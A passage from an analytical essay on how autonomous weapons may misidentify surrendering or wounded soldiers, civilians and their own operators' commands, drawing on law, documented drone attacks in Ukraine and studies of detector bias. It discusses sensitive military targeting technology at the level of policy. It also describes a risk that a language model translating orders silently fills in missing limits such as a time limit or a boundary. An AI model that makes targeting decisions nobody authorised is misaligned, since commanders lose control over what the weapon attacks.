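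Incapacity needs a different argument, because an unconscious soldier expresses nothing. Wood relies on Article 41's test of what the attacker should have recognised. Infantry clearing a trench can see a wounded man and hear him scream. A helicopter crew supporting them has much less information, and a jet pilot making repeated passes has almost none. The crew and the pilot are not legally required to know what only the infantry could know. This follows from the Rendulic rule, established in a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Severe wounds do not protect a soldier who can still fight.

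By this reasoning, the standard for an autonomous weapon depends on its distance from the fighting and on its sensors, and becomes stricter as the sensors improve. This may be more demanding than it sounds, because a jet is over a trench for only a second or two, while a small drone can hover ten metres from a wounded man and film him for several minutes. The drone may get a better view than an infantryman coming round a corner under fire. If its camera records that the man has lost a leg and the software has no category for this, it is hard to say that the information was unavailable. In Wood's view, a weapon's limitations restrict where an army may use it and do not excuse the army afterwards.

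In a footnote, Wood goes further than his main argument. He writes that an autonomous weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy fighter would be unlawful, because the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. All autonomous weapons therefore arguably need at least a minimal means of recognising who is out of the fight, unless armies use them in ways that avoid the problem, such as a single strike after which the weapon cannot kill the people it has just wounded. This position is quite close to Sparrow's. Both would allow a weapon that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity to make a short, well-checked attack, but would find it hard to accept one that searches for targets over a wide area for hours.

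### The sentry gun in the demilitarised zone

Wood also says that some weapons already recognise gestures of surrender. If so, Sparrow's doubts would be out of date. But in the supporting footnote, Wood says only that people have claimed this ability for certain South Korean systems, and cites two general-interest articles from 2015, one from the BBC and one from the website Lawfare.

The Lawfare article *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes the SGR-A1, a machine gun with cameras and pattern-recognition software that Samsung Techwin developed to guard the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Velez-Green writes that the gun can spot people up to two miles away by day, give spoken warnings and recognise when someone drops a weapon and raises their hands. It can fire from up to 800 metres at anyone who does not surrender. He reports no test or error rate for the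 surrender feature.

Other descriptions of the gun disagree even on simpler matters. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) found no sign that it could warn intruders before firing, and noted that it seemed to have no speakers or microphones. The design may have changed between 2007 and 2015, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

The nearest thing to a documented test is a 2007 photograph that Human Rights Watch (2012) published. The caption says that it shows a robot "during a test with a surrendering enemy soldier" and that the robot fires if a human grants the command. The photograph cannot show whether the software recognised the gesture or a person did so on a screen.

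Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1 is an autonomous weapon. In 2007 the leader of the Samsung team said that a human should make "the ultimate decision about shooting", which Velez-Green takes to mean that the robot could make it. He also cites several reports that the gun can work with a human on the loop. Samsung said that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots could not fire automatically. The sales literature, as quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*, calls the product a "remote controlled system". Velez-Green concludes that outsiders cannot be sure. He points out that neither the company nor the South Korean government could easily admit to an autonomous mode after their bad press. If the company is right, any software that recognises surrender only advises the person with the key.

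The demilitarised zone is also an unusually easy place to recognise surrender, because the gun stays in one place, films people from the front or side rather than from overhead, and encounters no civilians. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify any human in the zone as an enemy. A surrender detector that worked there might well fail on a drone over a village. Such a detector would still matter a great deal to the occasional North Korean soldier who defects across the zone, because only his raised hands would distinguish him from an attacker.

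The SGR-A1 may still be able to recognise surrender, since image-recognition software should by now be able to detect a man facing a fixed camera with his arms up. But the gun is weak evidence that weapons already do this reliably, because it is a single example, the feature is undocumented, and the gun may need a person's permission to fire.

### Three difficult cases

A drone that targets soldiers in enemy uniform could attack people it ought to spare even if its cameras and software never made a mistake, because somebody has to write the rule that turns what it detects into a decision, and that rule can be wrong. The table compares three rules. The sniper in the last column is healthy and waiting for a target.

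| Rule | Soldier with raised hands and a slung rifle | Wounded soldier lying still | Sniper lying still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack unless hands are up and no weapon is in view | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Attack unless hands are up | Spares | Attacks | Attacks |
| Attack only people who are aiming or firing | Spares | Spares | Spares until he aims |

**Raised hands, slung rifle.** A soldier walking with his rifle across his back may raise his hands as soon as he notices a drone, then fear that reaching for the sling will look like an attack. Article 41 does not require him to be unarmed, and he has probably met its conditions. But the ICRC commentary's example, which Wood uses, pairs raised hands with laying down arms. An engineer who followed that example literally would write the first rule in the table, and a weapon using that rule would kill the soldier.

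Sparrow could fairly say that this is why the weapon has to interpret what it sees. Infantry would have a simpler solution: they could shout at the man to drop the rifle and see what he does. A drone with a loudspeaker could try the same thing, if he could hear it and understood the language. His response would be better evidence than his posture. The case is therefore hard for software that classifies a single clip, but perhaps not for a weapon that can give an order and has time to wait for a response.

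A soldier lying still in a field may be unconscious from his wounds, in which case it is unlawful to attack him. He may also be asleep or waiting in ambush, and neither of these protects him from attack. Watching him for longer may not show which is true, since an unconscious man and a patient sniper can both lie still for an hour, and a drone may run out of battery before he moves.

Wood holds a remote attacker only to what it could reasonably know, but he also says that attackers must either be able to recognise incapacity or be unable to attack anyone who is not clearly still capable of fighting. For a drone that cannot recognise wounds, that leads to something like the third rule. This rule would protect the wounded man very well, but it would also spare every soldier who walks past with his rifle on his shoulder and let the sniper choose his moment. Sparrow considers a similar rule,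 under which weapons attack only forces that are firing, and expects that enemy troops would quickly learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon was within range. Few commanders would want a weapon with this limit.

The danger of attacking an incapacitated soldier is greatest when an autonomous weapon caused the injury. If one drone knocks a soldier unconscious, he is still in the same place and wearing the same uniform, so a second drone with the same target profile will identify him as a target just as the first did.

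Wood says attacking military vehicles is mainly a matter of recognising objects, and adds in a note that surrendering crews and nearby wounded are further challenges but "not insurmountable". Sparrow is also more hopeful about recognising surrender by tank crews than by infantry, because a reversed turret, open hatches and a crew standing outside make a distinctive pattern.

While they are still inside an armoured vehicle, a crew who have decided to surrender look exactly like a crew who are about to fire. They have not expressed an intention to surrender, so they remain lawful targets. When a hatch opens, the crew may be surrendering, running away or looking for something to shoot at, and a drone that has already begun its dive may have only a few seconds of video from which to tell. Some anti-tank weapons find vehicles by radar, sound or vibration, and may not detect an open hatch or a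 white flag. A surrender beacon, a radio transmitter that broadcasts an agreed signal, would help a crew whose equipment still worked, but not wounded men trapped in a wrecked vehicle with no power. The law protects these men if they cannot defend themselves, but a camera outside the vehicle cannot show that they are there.

### Surrenders to machines with people behind them

Soldiers have been surrendering to unmanned machines since the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a Pioneer, a small American drone. The Pioneer was unarmed, but it was spotting targets for the guns of the battleship USS Wisconsin, and the soldiers had good reason to connect the sound of its engine with the shells that followed. The drone only provided live video of the surrender. Its operators were watching, and the ship's crew could hold their fire.

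The war in Ukraine has made such encounters more common. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold the Ukrainian front line. The first enemy a Russian soldier meets may well be a drone or a robot. Ukraine published instructions on how to surrender to a drone in late 2022. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The pilots saw him on their screens, held off their attack and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. He walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines.

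In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By the brigade's account, a robot carrying explosives blew up at the Russians' position, and when another approached, the survivors held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators did not detonate the second robot, and drones guided the prisoners to Ukrainian troops.

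In both Ukrainian cases, a person was watching and could respond. The operators also did several things that would be difficult to program in advance, such as understanding an improvised sign and thinking of dropping a note. The captures partly answer Sparrow's worry about custody, since a drone can escort a prisoner as long as there are soldiers to receive him. But the side that took the prisoners supplied most of the evidence, and armies have little reason to publish footage of a man whose raised hands a pilot missed or ignored. The cases establish that people can surrender to a remotely controlled machine, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

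If a person approves every attack, that person could also recognise surrender or incapacity for the weapon. Sparrow considers this solution and finds that it would sacrifice much of the benefit of autonomy, because armies want autonomy largely for times when radio links fail or the fighting moves too fast for people to make good decisions.

### The attack near Bakhmut

Drones appear to have attacked with nobody watching in a Ukrainian test in 2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* made the test public on 10 June 2026, based on an account from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched on an AI mode called "Terminator", which was meant to find and attack any target in a set area. Kokhanovskyy said in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’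 drones to kill Russian soldiers* that there was no connection to the drones and no video from them.

According to a Ukrainian summary of the coverage by InternetUA (2026), piloted drones that checked the results found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. People inferred from the bodies that the autonomous drones had killed them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the attack as established, puts the dead at two or more and calls the drones a swarm, although it is unclear whether they coordinated. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and more cautiously says it still needs confirmation.

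That caution seems right, because the story depends on one man whose company makes drones. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same coverage said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions. His statement does not rule out a single experiment by someone else.

If the account is accurate, no person could have responded to a surrender, and the drones were set to attack whatever they found. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. This may be a salesman's exaggeration, but taken literally it describes the kind of weapon that Wood says would be unlawful. Wood's exception for single strikes might cover one drone that destroys itself on impact. It fits a group of ten less well, because a later drone could hit a man an earlier one had wounded.

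The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia also had no link to an operator, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, but investigators had its wreckage to examine. Near Bakhmut, the piloted drones arrived after the attack was over, so their footage could show the bodies but not whether either man had put his hands up.

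## How can a weapon misread civilians?

A surrendering soldier has to make his intention clear, but a civilian doesn't have to signal anything. A woman walking to a well has no reason to announce that she is a civilian and no recognised gesture for doing so. A weapon that attacks people therefore has to infer her status from indirect evidence, such as what she carries and wears, how she moves, where she is and who is with her.

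Uniforms make the inference easier because armies design them to be recognised, but Human Rights Watch points out in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that fighters in today's conflicts may not wear them. Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, add in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) that a target profile for such fighters has to rely on assumptions about hostile behaviour, functions and characteristics. Such an assumption may be true of most fighters and also of many civilians.

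### What people carry, wear and do

A rifle is probably the most useful cue, but it is hard to see from the height drones search from. The median pedestrian in the HIT-UAV thermal images is 19 pixels tall. If that is a standing adult, each pixel covers about nine centimetres. A rifle would then be about ten pixels long and one wide, and would look much like a spade or a crutch.

Flying closer helps only partly. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) reports that gun-like objects in the background cause false alarms, and that taking the person's posture into account corrected some of them. Posture might keep a system from mistaking a farmer with a hoe over his shoulder for a gunman, but it would help less with a photographer, who raises a long lens to his eye and points it much as a rifleman would.

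Software can recognise a gun correctly and still misjudge the person holding it. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a prototype for remote-controlled vehicles that labels anyone with a gun a probable terrorist and anyone without one a civilian. It would mislabel a shepherd carrying a shotgun, as well as a man burying a bomb who has no gun. The prototype is ten years old and its designers proposed refining it, but any profile that treats a gun as proof that someone is a combatant has the same weakness. Bruun and Bo give the example of armed men who are hunting or taking part in a celebration where people traditionally carry rifles.

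Clothing is a good cue for telling civilians from combatants only when civilians wear nothing that resembles a uniform. Farmers and hunters buy army surplus jackets because they are cheap and warm.

Movement is a particularly unreliable cue because the weapon's arrival changes how people move. When an armed drone appears over a street, civilians and soldiers alike run for doorways and crouch behind walls. A classifier trained on footage of infantry dashing between positions could label a family's run for shelter as a military manoeuvre. Human Rights Watch raises a similar worry about policing, where people may not know how to behave in front of a machine and it may register their fear as a threat.

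An experimental drone system in *Eye in the Sky* (2018) labelled people as violent based on the angles between their limbs. To get those angles, the software located each person's joints and connected them into a skeleton. If it misplaced an elbow, the label could change. Even if it located every joint correctly, a man throwing a grenade would produce much the same angles as a man throwing a stone at a stray dog.

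Location is often combined with age and sex as a cue that someone is a fighter. In 2023 the State of Palestine warned the UN expert group that a weapon "may associate all military-aged males with combatancy", according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Armies made this assumption before the software existed, and a SIPRI background paper (2024) refers to a literature on their treating men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets. Near a front line, such men include those who stayed to look after cattle or elderly parents. Phone records may not distinguish them from fighters either. Human Rights Watch notes that phone masts give only an approximate position and can't establish who has the phone. Bruun and Bo describe a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also use them heavily.

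Who people are with can be equally misleading. Bruun and Bo suggest that software trained to find temporary command centres might mistake a religious gathering for one if its training data contained few examples of local customs.

Engineers could require several cues at once, but this helps less than it seems to, because cues often share an innocent cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 fighters without uniforms live among 9,950 civilians in a farming district. Four in five fighters carry a long object and four in five move in groups of men, so about 32 do both. Among civilians, 4 per cent carry a long object and 5 per cent move in groups of men. If the two cues were unrelated, about 20 civilians would show both, and 62 per cent of the people who matched would be fighters. But men with hoes tend to walk to the fields together. If half of the 398 civilians with long objects are in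 such groups, 199 civilians match and the share of fighters falls to 14 per cent, which an engineer would not discover by testing each cue separately.

A weapon could also issue a warning and check how people respond, which might save a soldier with a slung rifle. But it might treat a civilian's failure to answer as defiance. Human Rights Watch notes that a deaf person cannot hear an order, a blind person cannot see a visual warning, and someone with a speech difficulty or an intellectual disability may struggle to give the expected reply. Small children and people who speak another language might also fail to answer adequately. Other people will answer and be misunderstood. Human Rights Watch cites studies that found speech recognition works less well for women and for Black speakers. Those studies tested civilian products, so the size of the gap for a loudspeaker and microphone on a drone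 is unknown.

### When civilians lose their protection

Correctly identifying someone as a civilian does not always settle whether attacking them is lawful. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines direct participation as a person's specific involvement in acts of hostility, as distinct from the general conduct of the war. A baker who supplies an army with bread, for example, helps its war effort but is still protected from attack.

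The definitions draw on guidance that the lawyer Nils Melzer wrote for the ICRC in 2009. That guidance, which some governments dispute in part, sets three tests. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects. It must cause the harm directly. The person must be acting in support of one side and against another. All three tests depend on facts such as purpose and destination, which an image may not show. In each of these invented cases, the camera could record the same thing whether or not the person was taking part.

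| What the camera records | Direct participation | No direct participation |
|---|---|---|
| A man digging beside a road at night | He is burying a mine in the path of a convoy | He is clearing a drain after dark because drones fly by day |
| A woman telephoning as tanks pass | She is giving their position to gunners | She is telling her sister which road to avoid |
| A driver taking crates towards the front | He is delivering shells to a battery that is firing | He is delivering bottled water to a village |
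| A man on a roof with a rifle | He is covering an ambush | He is guarding his house against looters |

A better camera would help with the crates if they were open, but not with the telephone call. More surveillance might help with the call, for instance if an army intercepted it, but the intercept would have to reach the weapon and be matched to the right woman before the attack.

A civilian's status can also change overnight, because civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time" as they take a direct part in hostilities. In the ICRC's view, a farmer who fires a mortar on Monday night and ploughs his field on Tuesday has regained his protection, unless he has a continuing combat role in an armed group. A weapon that matched his coat to Monday's footage could attack him on Tuesday for an act that no longer made him a target. Without that footage, it could not determine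 whether he belonged to an armed group.

An operator who sees the same picture may not be able to tell either, but he can ask a nearby patrol or wait for the driver to unload. A weapon that strictly applied Article 50(1), the rule on doubtful cases, would not attack in any of the four cases. It would then probably attack very few fighters without uniforms, the people an army would need such a profile to identify.

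### Who gets missed

The best measurements of bias come from software for self-driving cars. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images, with people labelled by age, sex and, in one American collection, skin tone. On average, the detectors missed children 20 percentage points more often than adults. The overall gaps by sex and skin tone were much smaller, at 1.2 and 0.4 points, although the detectors missed women noticeably more often than men at night. Children take up less of an image, which may explain part of the age gap. They also look small from the air, so a weapon could miss them for the same reason.

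Posture also affects whether a detector notices a person. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on almost 195,000 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities. The detectors missed people with their legs together, who are usually standing still, more often than people with a bent knee or spread legs, who are usually walking. They also missed people more often when their elbows were straight or when they were seen from the side. Hidden legs caused more misses than a hidden head. With one detector, ALFNet, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about 30 percentage points and a hidden nose by about four. Civilians' legs are often hidden, for instance by wheat in a field or by a garden wall.

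At that same threshold, ALFNet missed 44 per cent of all pedestrians and another detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 8 per cent. Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest bias on every attribute. A manufacturer could therefore reduce these biases considerably by choosing a better detector, if it tested for them and the weapon's computer could run that detector fast enough.

A weapon may fail to detect civilians in the dark. In *AegisBench* (2026), a test of software for search-and-rescue drones, three types of detector found nobody in low light in either of two image collections, even with a lower confidence threshold. Thermal cameras would avoid much of this problem. Trees also make people harder to detect. Venkat and Anjali describe software that flags anything unusual in an image. On colour footage that police shot from about 300 metres above a forest, fewer than 3.5 per cent of its detections were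 correct. Civilians hiding from the fighting are likely to be in dark or wooded places, and to be keeping still.

A weapon that fails to detect people endangers them when it attacks something beside them, though the same failure can protect them from a weapon that targets people. Bruun and Bo treat this danger as a separate way for bias to cause harm, in which software that checks an area for civilians may overlook those who look, move or act unlike the people in its training data. Suppose a drone is programmed to break off its attack on a truck if it detects anyone within 30 metres, but it misses 20 per cent of adults. With the gap between adults and children that Li and colleagues measured, it would miss 40 per cent of children, so the attack would go ahead twice as often with a lone child by the truck as with a lone adult.

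This calculation uses a figure from street cameras in Europe and the United States, and nobody should expect it to hold for a drone over a village elsewhere. Neither study tested a weapon. Both measured only whether software detected a person, so they don't show how often a weapon would mistake a civilian for a fighter.

### Disability, dress and other likely biases

The evidence on people with disabilities consists mostly of reasons to expect errors. Few public collections of street images distinguish people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes from other pedestrians, according to *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a collection of more than 28,000 images to fill the gap. Labelling such images is hard even for specialists. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) excluded 75 PMMA images from its test because the labels called the wheelchairs powered,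 while PMMA's own description called them self-propelled. It also cautions that softmax classifiers can assign high confidence to their classification of a mobility aid they were never trained on.

Software that works from joints has a more basic problem with amputees. *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (2026) points out that the standard scheme for marking joints assumes an able-bodied person, and a carbon-fibre running blade has no ankle to mark. *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2026) adds that software which reconstructs a body in three dimensions inherits any mistakes in marking the joints. A weapon might then misjudge how an amputee was moving or what he was doing with his arms. Wars produce many amputees, who are rare in photographs of peaceful cities.

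Human Rights Watch describes how a weapon could mistake a cane for a gun, especially if the cane was shiny and its owner held it close to his body. This is plausible because gun detectors can mistake similar objects for guns, but Human Rights Watch doesn't report a test of it. It does report that a scholar tested an AI model on the case of a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair. The model predicted forward movement and would have used force. Further training data made it more confident in the mistake. This was a single case, and it tested a model that a weapon could use, not an actual weapon.

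Human Rights Watch also cites error rates for three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph of the face. They were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time. For darker-skinned women, one system was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time and the other two more than 34 per cent. This measured bias is large, but a drone at 100 metres captures almost no facial detail. Li and colleagues, who found a 0.4-point gap for skin tone, tested something closer to what a weapon does, though their data also come from street level and from a single collection.

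There is even less evidence about dress. Nguyen and colleagues list varied outfits and body shapes among the things that make people hard to detect from the air, but we can't tell from that list whether a detector trained in Germany would miss more people in long robes. An army that planned to use such a weapon where people wear robes ought to test this, and the test would be cheap.

Some of these biases may cause opposite errors. Human Rights Watch expects a weapon trained on old military footage, in which most fighters are men, to mistake civilian men for fighters more often than civilian women. A check for bystanders, however, might miss women at night and children at any time. The same weapon could therefore mistake a father for a fighter and fail to detect his daughter next to him.

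### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a report for The New York Times, Kramer (2026) gave the first detailed account of civilians killed by a Russian drone of this kind. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

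The drone was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same report. Investigators found no antennas on the drones they examined, but they found cameras and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer's memory was not encrypted. It held images of the terrain, which would let the drone follow landmarks, and code that showed which objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

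The investigators used this evidence to reconstruct the attack. People chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. Once it was close, its software selected the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone never reached them because it failed to get round a nearby building.

The account rests on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, as reported by The New York Times. Semafor's report, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), credits the Times, as do Meduza and The Insider, so their coverage adds no independent confirmation. Two pieces of evidence come from outside Ukraine. Nvidia confirmed the identity of the computers that the Times photographed in two other drones, and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But Meduza notes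 that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering the drone by radio, but weaker evidence that it selected its own target. A drone flying to stored coordinates would also be silent, and it might carry the same computer just to compare the ground with its terrain images. The code distinguishes these two kinds of drone, but the published descriptions of it come from the Ukrainian side, which has an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Still, the account is specific and fits the hardware, and it is much better documented than the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut.

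If the account is right, the attack is poor evidence that autonomous weapons mistake civilians for fighters. The software was matching objects, and nothing reported suggests that it searched for people or tried to identify them. By contrast, the ten drones near Bakhmut had orders to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). In Zaporizhzhia, a perfect propane tank detector would have made the attack worse if it had guided the drone to a tank with people standing around it.

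The attack shows how little protection people get from a weapon that attacks only objects. Running away is about as clear a signal as a civilian can give, but on this account no part of the drone's software could register it. Kramer mentions an argument that weapons should have AI because it lets them detect what they are about to hit, which an ordinary shell can't do. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a camera, so it might well have filmed the people near the petrol station, but that would have helped them only if its makers had also programmed it to turn away from people.

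Much of the blame also seems to lie with decisions people made before the launch. Local air defence officials said Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres in the city. The drone hit the wall because its navigation failed, which can also happen to a piloted drone. Legal responsibility for the three deaths is a separate question.

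### Keeping weapons away from civilians

Armies could avoid most of these errors by never relying on a weapon to judge people. Bruun and Bo recommend limiting autonomous weapons to situations that don't require assessing human activity or characteristics. Their example of a low-risk use is an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in an area without civilians. A weapon that attacks only warships on the open sea doesn't need to distinguish a hoe from a rifle or have wheelchairs in its training data. The idea has some diplomatic support. In April 2026, the chair of the UN expert group called on states to limit each weapon's operation to a defined perimeter, among other measures, JURIST reports.

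This is a strong argument, and it probably resolves the worst cases, but it assumes that the target can be identified by its shape alone. A tank usually can be, but armies also use pickups, vans and requisitioned buses, and whether one of these is a military objective depends on who is using it and for what. A weapon that attacks such vehicles still has to assess human activity.

It also depends on the area being empty and staying empty. If the weapon does the checking, it relies on detectors that have trouble detecting children, people keeping still and people in the dark. If an operator checks before launch, that check may be out of date by the time of the attack, especially if the weapon searches for hours. A perimeter on a map limits where the weapon may go but doesn't keep people out, and a drone that goes off course may crash outside it.

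The restriction also doesn't help when the army launching the weapon ignores it. The operators in the Ukrainian account sent their drone to a petrol station in a city. Other armies may accept the principle but find it too limiting, because many of the fighters they want to attack are in towns or wear no uniform. They could then order a district evacuated and declare it free of civilians, but some people will have been too old or ill to leave, and others will come back to feed their animals.

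## How can a weapon misread its own operators?

Operators share a code with the weapon and have some training in using it, so the weapon should misread them much less often than it misreads civilians. In many of the remaining cases, the weapon correctly recognizes the message and carries it out, but the operator left something out, sent it by mistake or thought the weapon was in a different state. Sometimes the weapon attacks because no message arrives.

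### Tasks with missing limits

Suppose a company commander points to a wood on the map and tells a lieutenant to clear it by noon. The commander doesn't mention that an ambulance uses the track through the trees or that a neighbouring platoon is due at eleven. The lieutenant knows about the platoon, asks about the track, and would stop and radio back if she found villagers sheltering in the wood.

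To give an autonomous weapon the same task, an operator has to turn it into an area, a time limit and a target profile. If the area includes the track and the profile is "vehicle", the ambulance is a target, and so are the platoon's trucks if they drive in before noon. A weapon that attacks them has no technical fault and has kept to every limit it was given.

Armies leave things out of orders on purpose. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and which NATO has adopted as its overall philosophy. The commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result she wants, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Australian doctrine sums this up as "what not how". Mission command depends on mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem and a duty to use initiative. The order "clear the wood"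 can be so short because most of its limits come from that shared understanding.

Hepworth and colleagues want armies to work with machines in a similar way. They argue that "meaningful human control", a popular phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, assumes simple machines and a commander who micromanages them. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, but accept that mission command only partly suits machines. When they ask whether a machine can meet each of its principles, they answer "Yes and No" for several, depending on the machine's capabilities and its role among the people around it.

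That answer seems right, and it is the main reason to be wary of the proposal. A commander who stops controlling a weapon and starts commanding it will spell out fewer limits, and the weapon is least likely to have the limits she leaves unstated. Human subordinates also misjudge their commanders' wishes, but a lieutenant who finds villagers in the wood can at least notice that something unexpected has happened.

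Operators can write more detailed instructions, such as excluding the track or having the weapon break off if it detects more than a few people. This helps with the exceptions somebody thinks of, but a form with sixty fields encourages a tired operator to accept the defaults.

### Gestures

A soldier on patrol may want to direct a drone or ground robot with gestures, without looking at a screen or making a noise. In *UAV-GESTURE*, Perera, Law and Chahl (2019) published what they believed was the first outdoor collection of such signals filmed from a moving drone. They chose 13 gestures from a manual of aircraft handling signals, including "hover", "land" and "wave off". The drone hovered in front of one person at a time on a road through a wheat field, keeping the person near the middle of the picture. Eight people took part, none of them professional aircraft handlers, though the paper lists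 ten because two came on both days. Software that tracked the movement and appearance of body parts identified the gesture correctly 91.9 per cent of the time.

That score was a baseline for others to beat, and it is now seven years old. Every clip contained one of the 13 gestures, so the test could not measure how often the software would mistake another movement, such as swatting a fly, for a command. The software also used the whole of each clip, which lasted 12.5 seconds on average and showed the gesture five to ten times, whereas an operator waving off an armed drone needs it to respond to the first wave.

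A high average score can also hide a failure on a critical gesture. Software that missed every "wave off" but recognised the other 12 gestures perfectly would score 92.3 per cent if all 13 came up equally often. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the paper gives no figures for individual gestures that would rule it out.

Newer systems use general-purpose models. *A Data Capture and Gesture Recognition System to Enable Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rolly, May 2025) describes a system that a University of Virginia team built for the US Army, mainly for search and rescue. A camera records colour and depth, and software selects key frames for a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The model draws on reference material and reasons in steps before choosing one of seven upper-body military gestures. The system then sends the matching command to a robot. In the team's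 trials, the system was right about 80 per cent of the time.

The two scores don't show that gesture recognition has got worse, because the gestures, the people and the tests were all different. But a system that scores 80 per cent gets one command in five wrong. That error rate is tolerable for a robot carrying stretchers but far too high for a weapon.

Limiting a drone to one enrolled operator, as in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026), should stop an enemy from waving it towards a new target, but if the operator is hit, nobody else can wave it off. Range is also a problem. The 2026 search-and-rescue framework that put the practical limit for gestures at about 12 metres was not designed for weapons, but an attack drone will seldom be that close to its operator after launch. Gestures are therefore likely to matter more for ground robots that move with a squad.

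### Spoken orders and language models

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that would turn a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for groups of drones, boats and ground vehicles. In the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement (DIU, 2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said he wanted people to give orders in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, any member of the armed forces should be able to do this without a remote pilot's special training.

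Companies in the contest advance through increasingly difficult stages. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The Pentagon said on 19 November that it would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, outsiders cannot use the results to judge how often these systems misunderstand an order.

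Older voice controls listen for fixed phrases, so "attack truck two" might work but "hit the one behind it" does not. A language model can handle both, and it can ask which truck the speaker means. It can also write the instructions for many different machines. Scout AI, which sells this kind of software, says its product reads each vehicle's documentation and then generates commands in the format the vehicle already accepts.

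When a fixed-phrase system fails to recognise an order, it usually does nothing, whereas a language model will usually still produce a command, which may look valid. If the commander forgot to set a time limit, the model might fill in two hours because that is typical, and the drone's software could not distinguish that number from one the commander had chosen. A mistake in a vehicle's manual could also cause a mistake in the commands the model writes.

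DroneDJ (2026) reports that several people close to the contest told Bloomberg it was critical to restrict generative AI to translation and to keep humans in the loop. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) says that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority.

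This restriction is sensible but weaker than it sounds. Before software can translate "clear that wood" into digital instructions, something has to supply the boundary, time limit and target types that the speaker left out. If the language model supplies them, it makes much of the decision about what the weapon will attack, even though nobody gave it targeting authority.

### Reading the order back

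Supporters of voice command can reply that aviation solved a similar problem long ago. Pilots and controllers use a small vocabulary with fixed meanings. The pilot reads back important instructions, and the controller listens for mistakes.

Accidents shaped some of these habits. In March 1977, a KLM airliner on Tenerife started its take-off without clearance. The controller said "OK" and then told the crew to stand by, but another aircraft transmitted at the same moment and partly drowned out the second half of the message. The KLM jet hit a Pan Am jet on the runway, and 583 people died. Controllers now use the word "take-off" only to give a take-off clearance or to cancel one.

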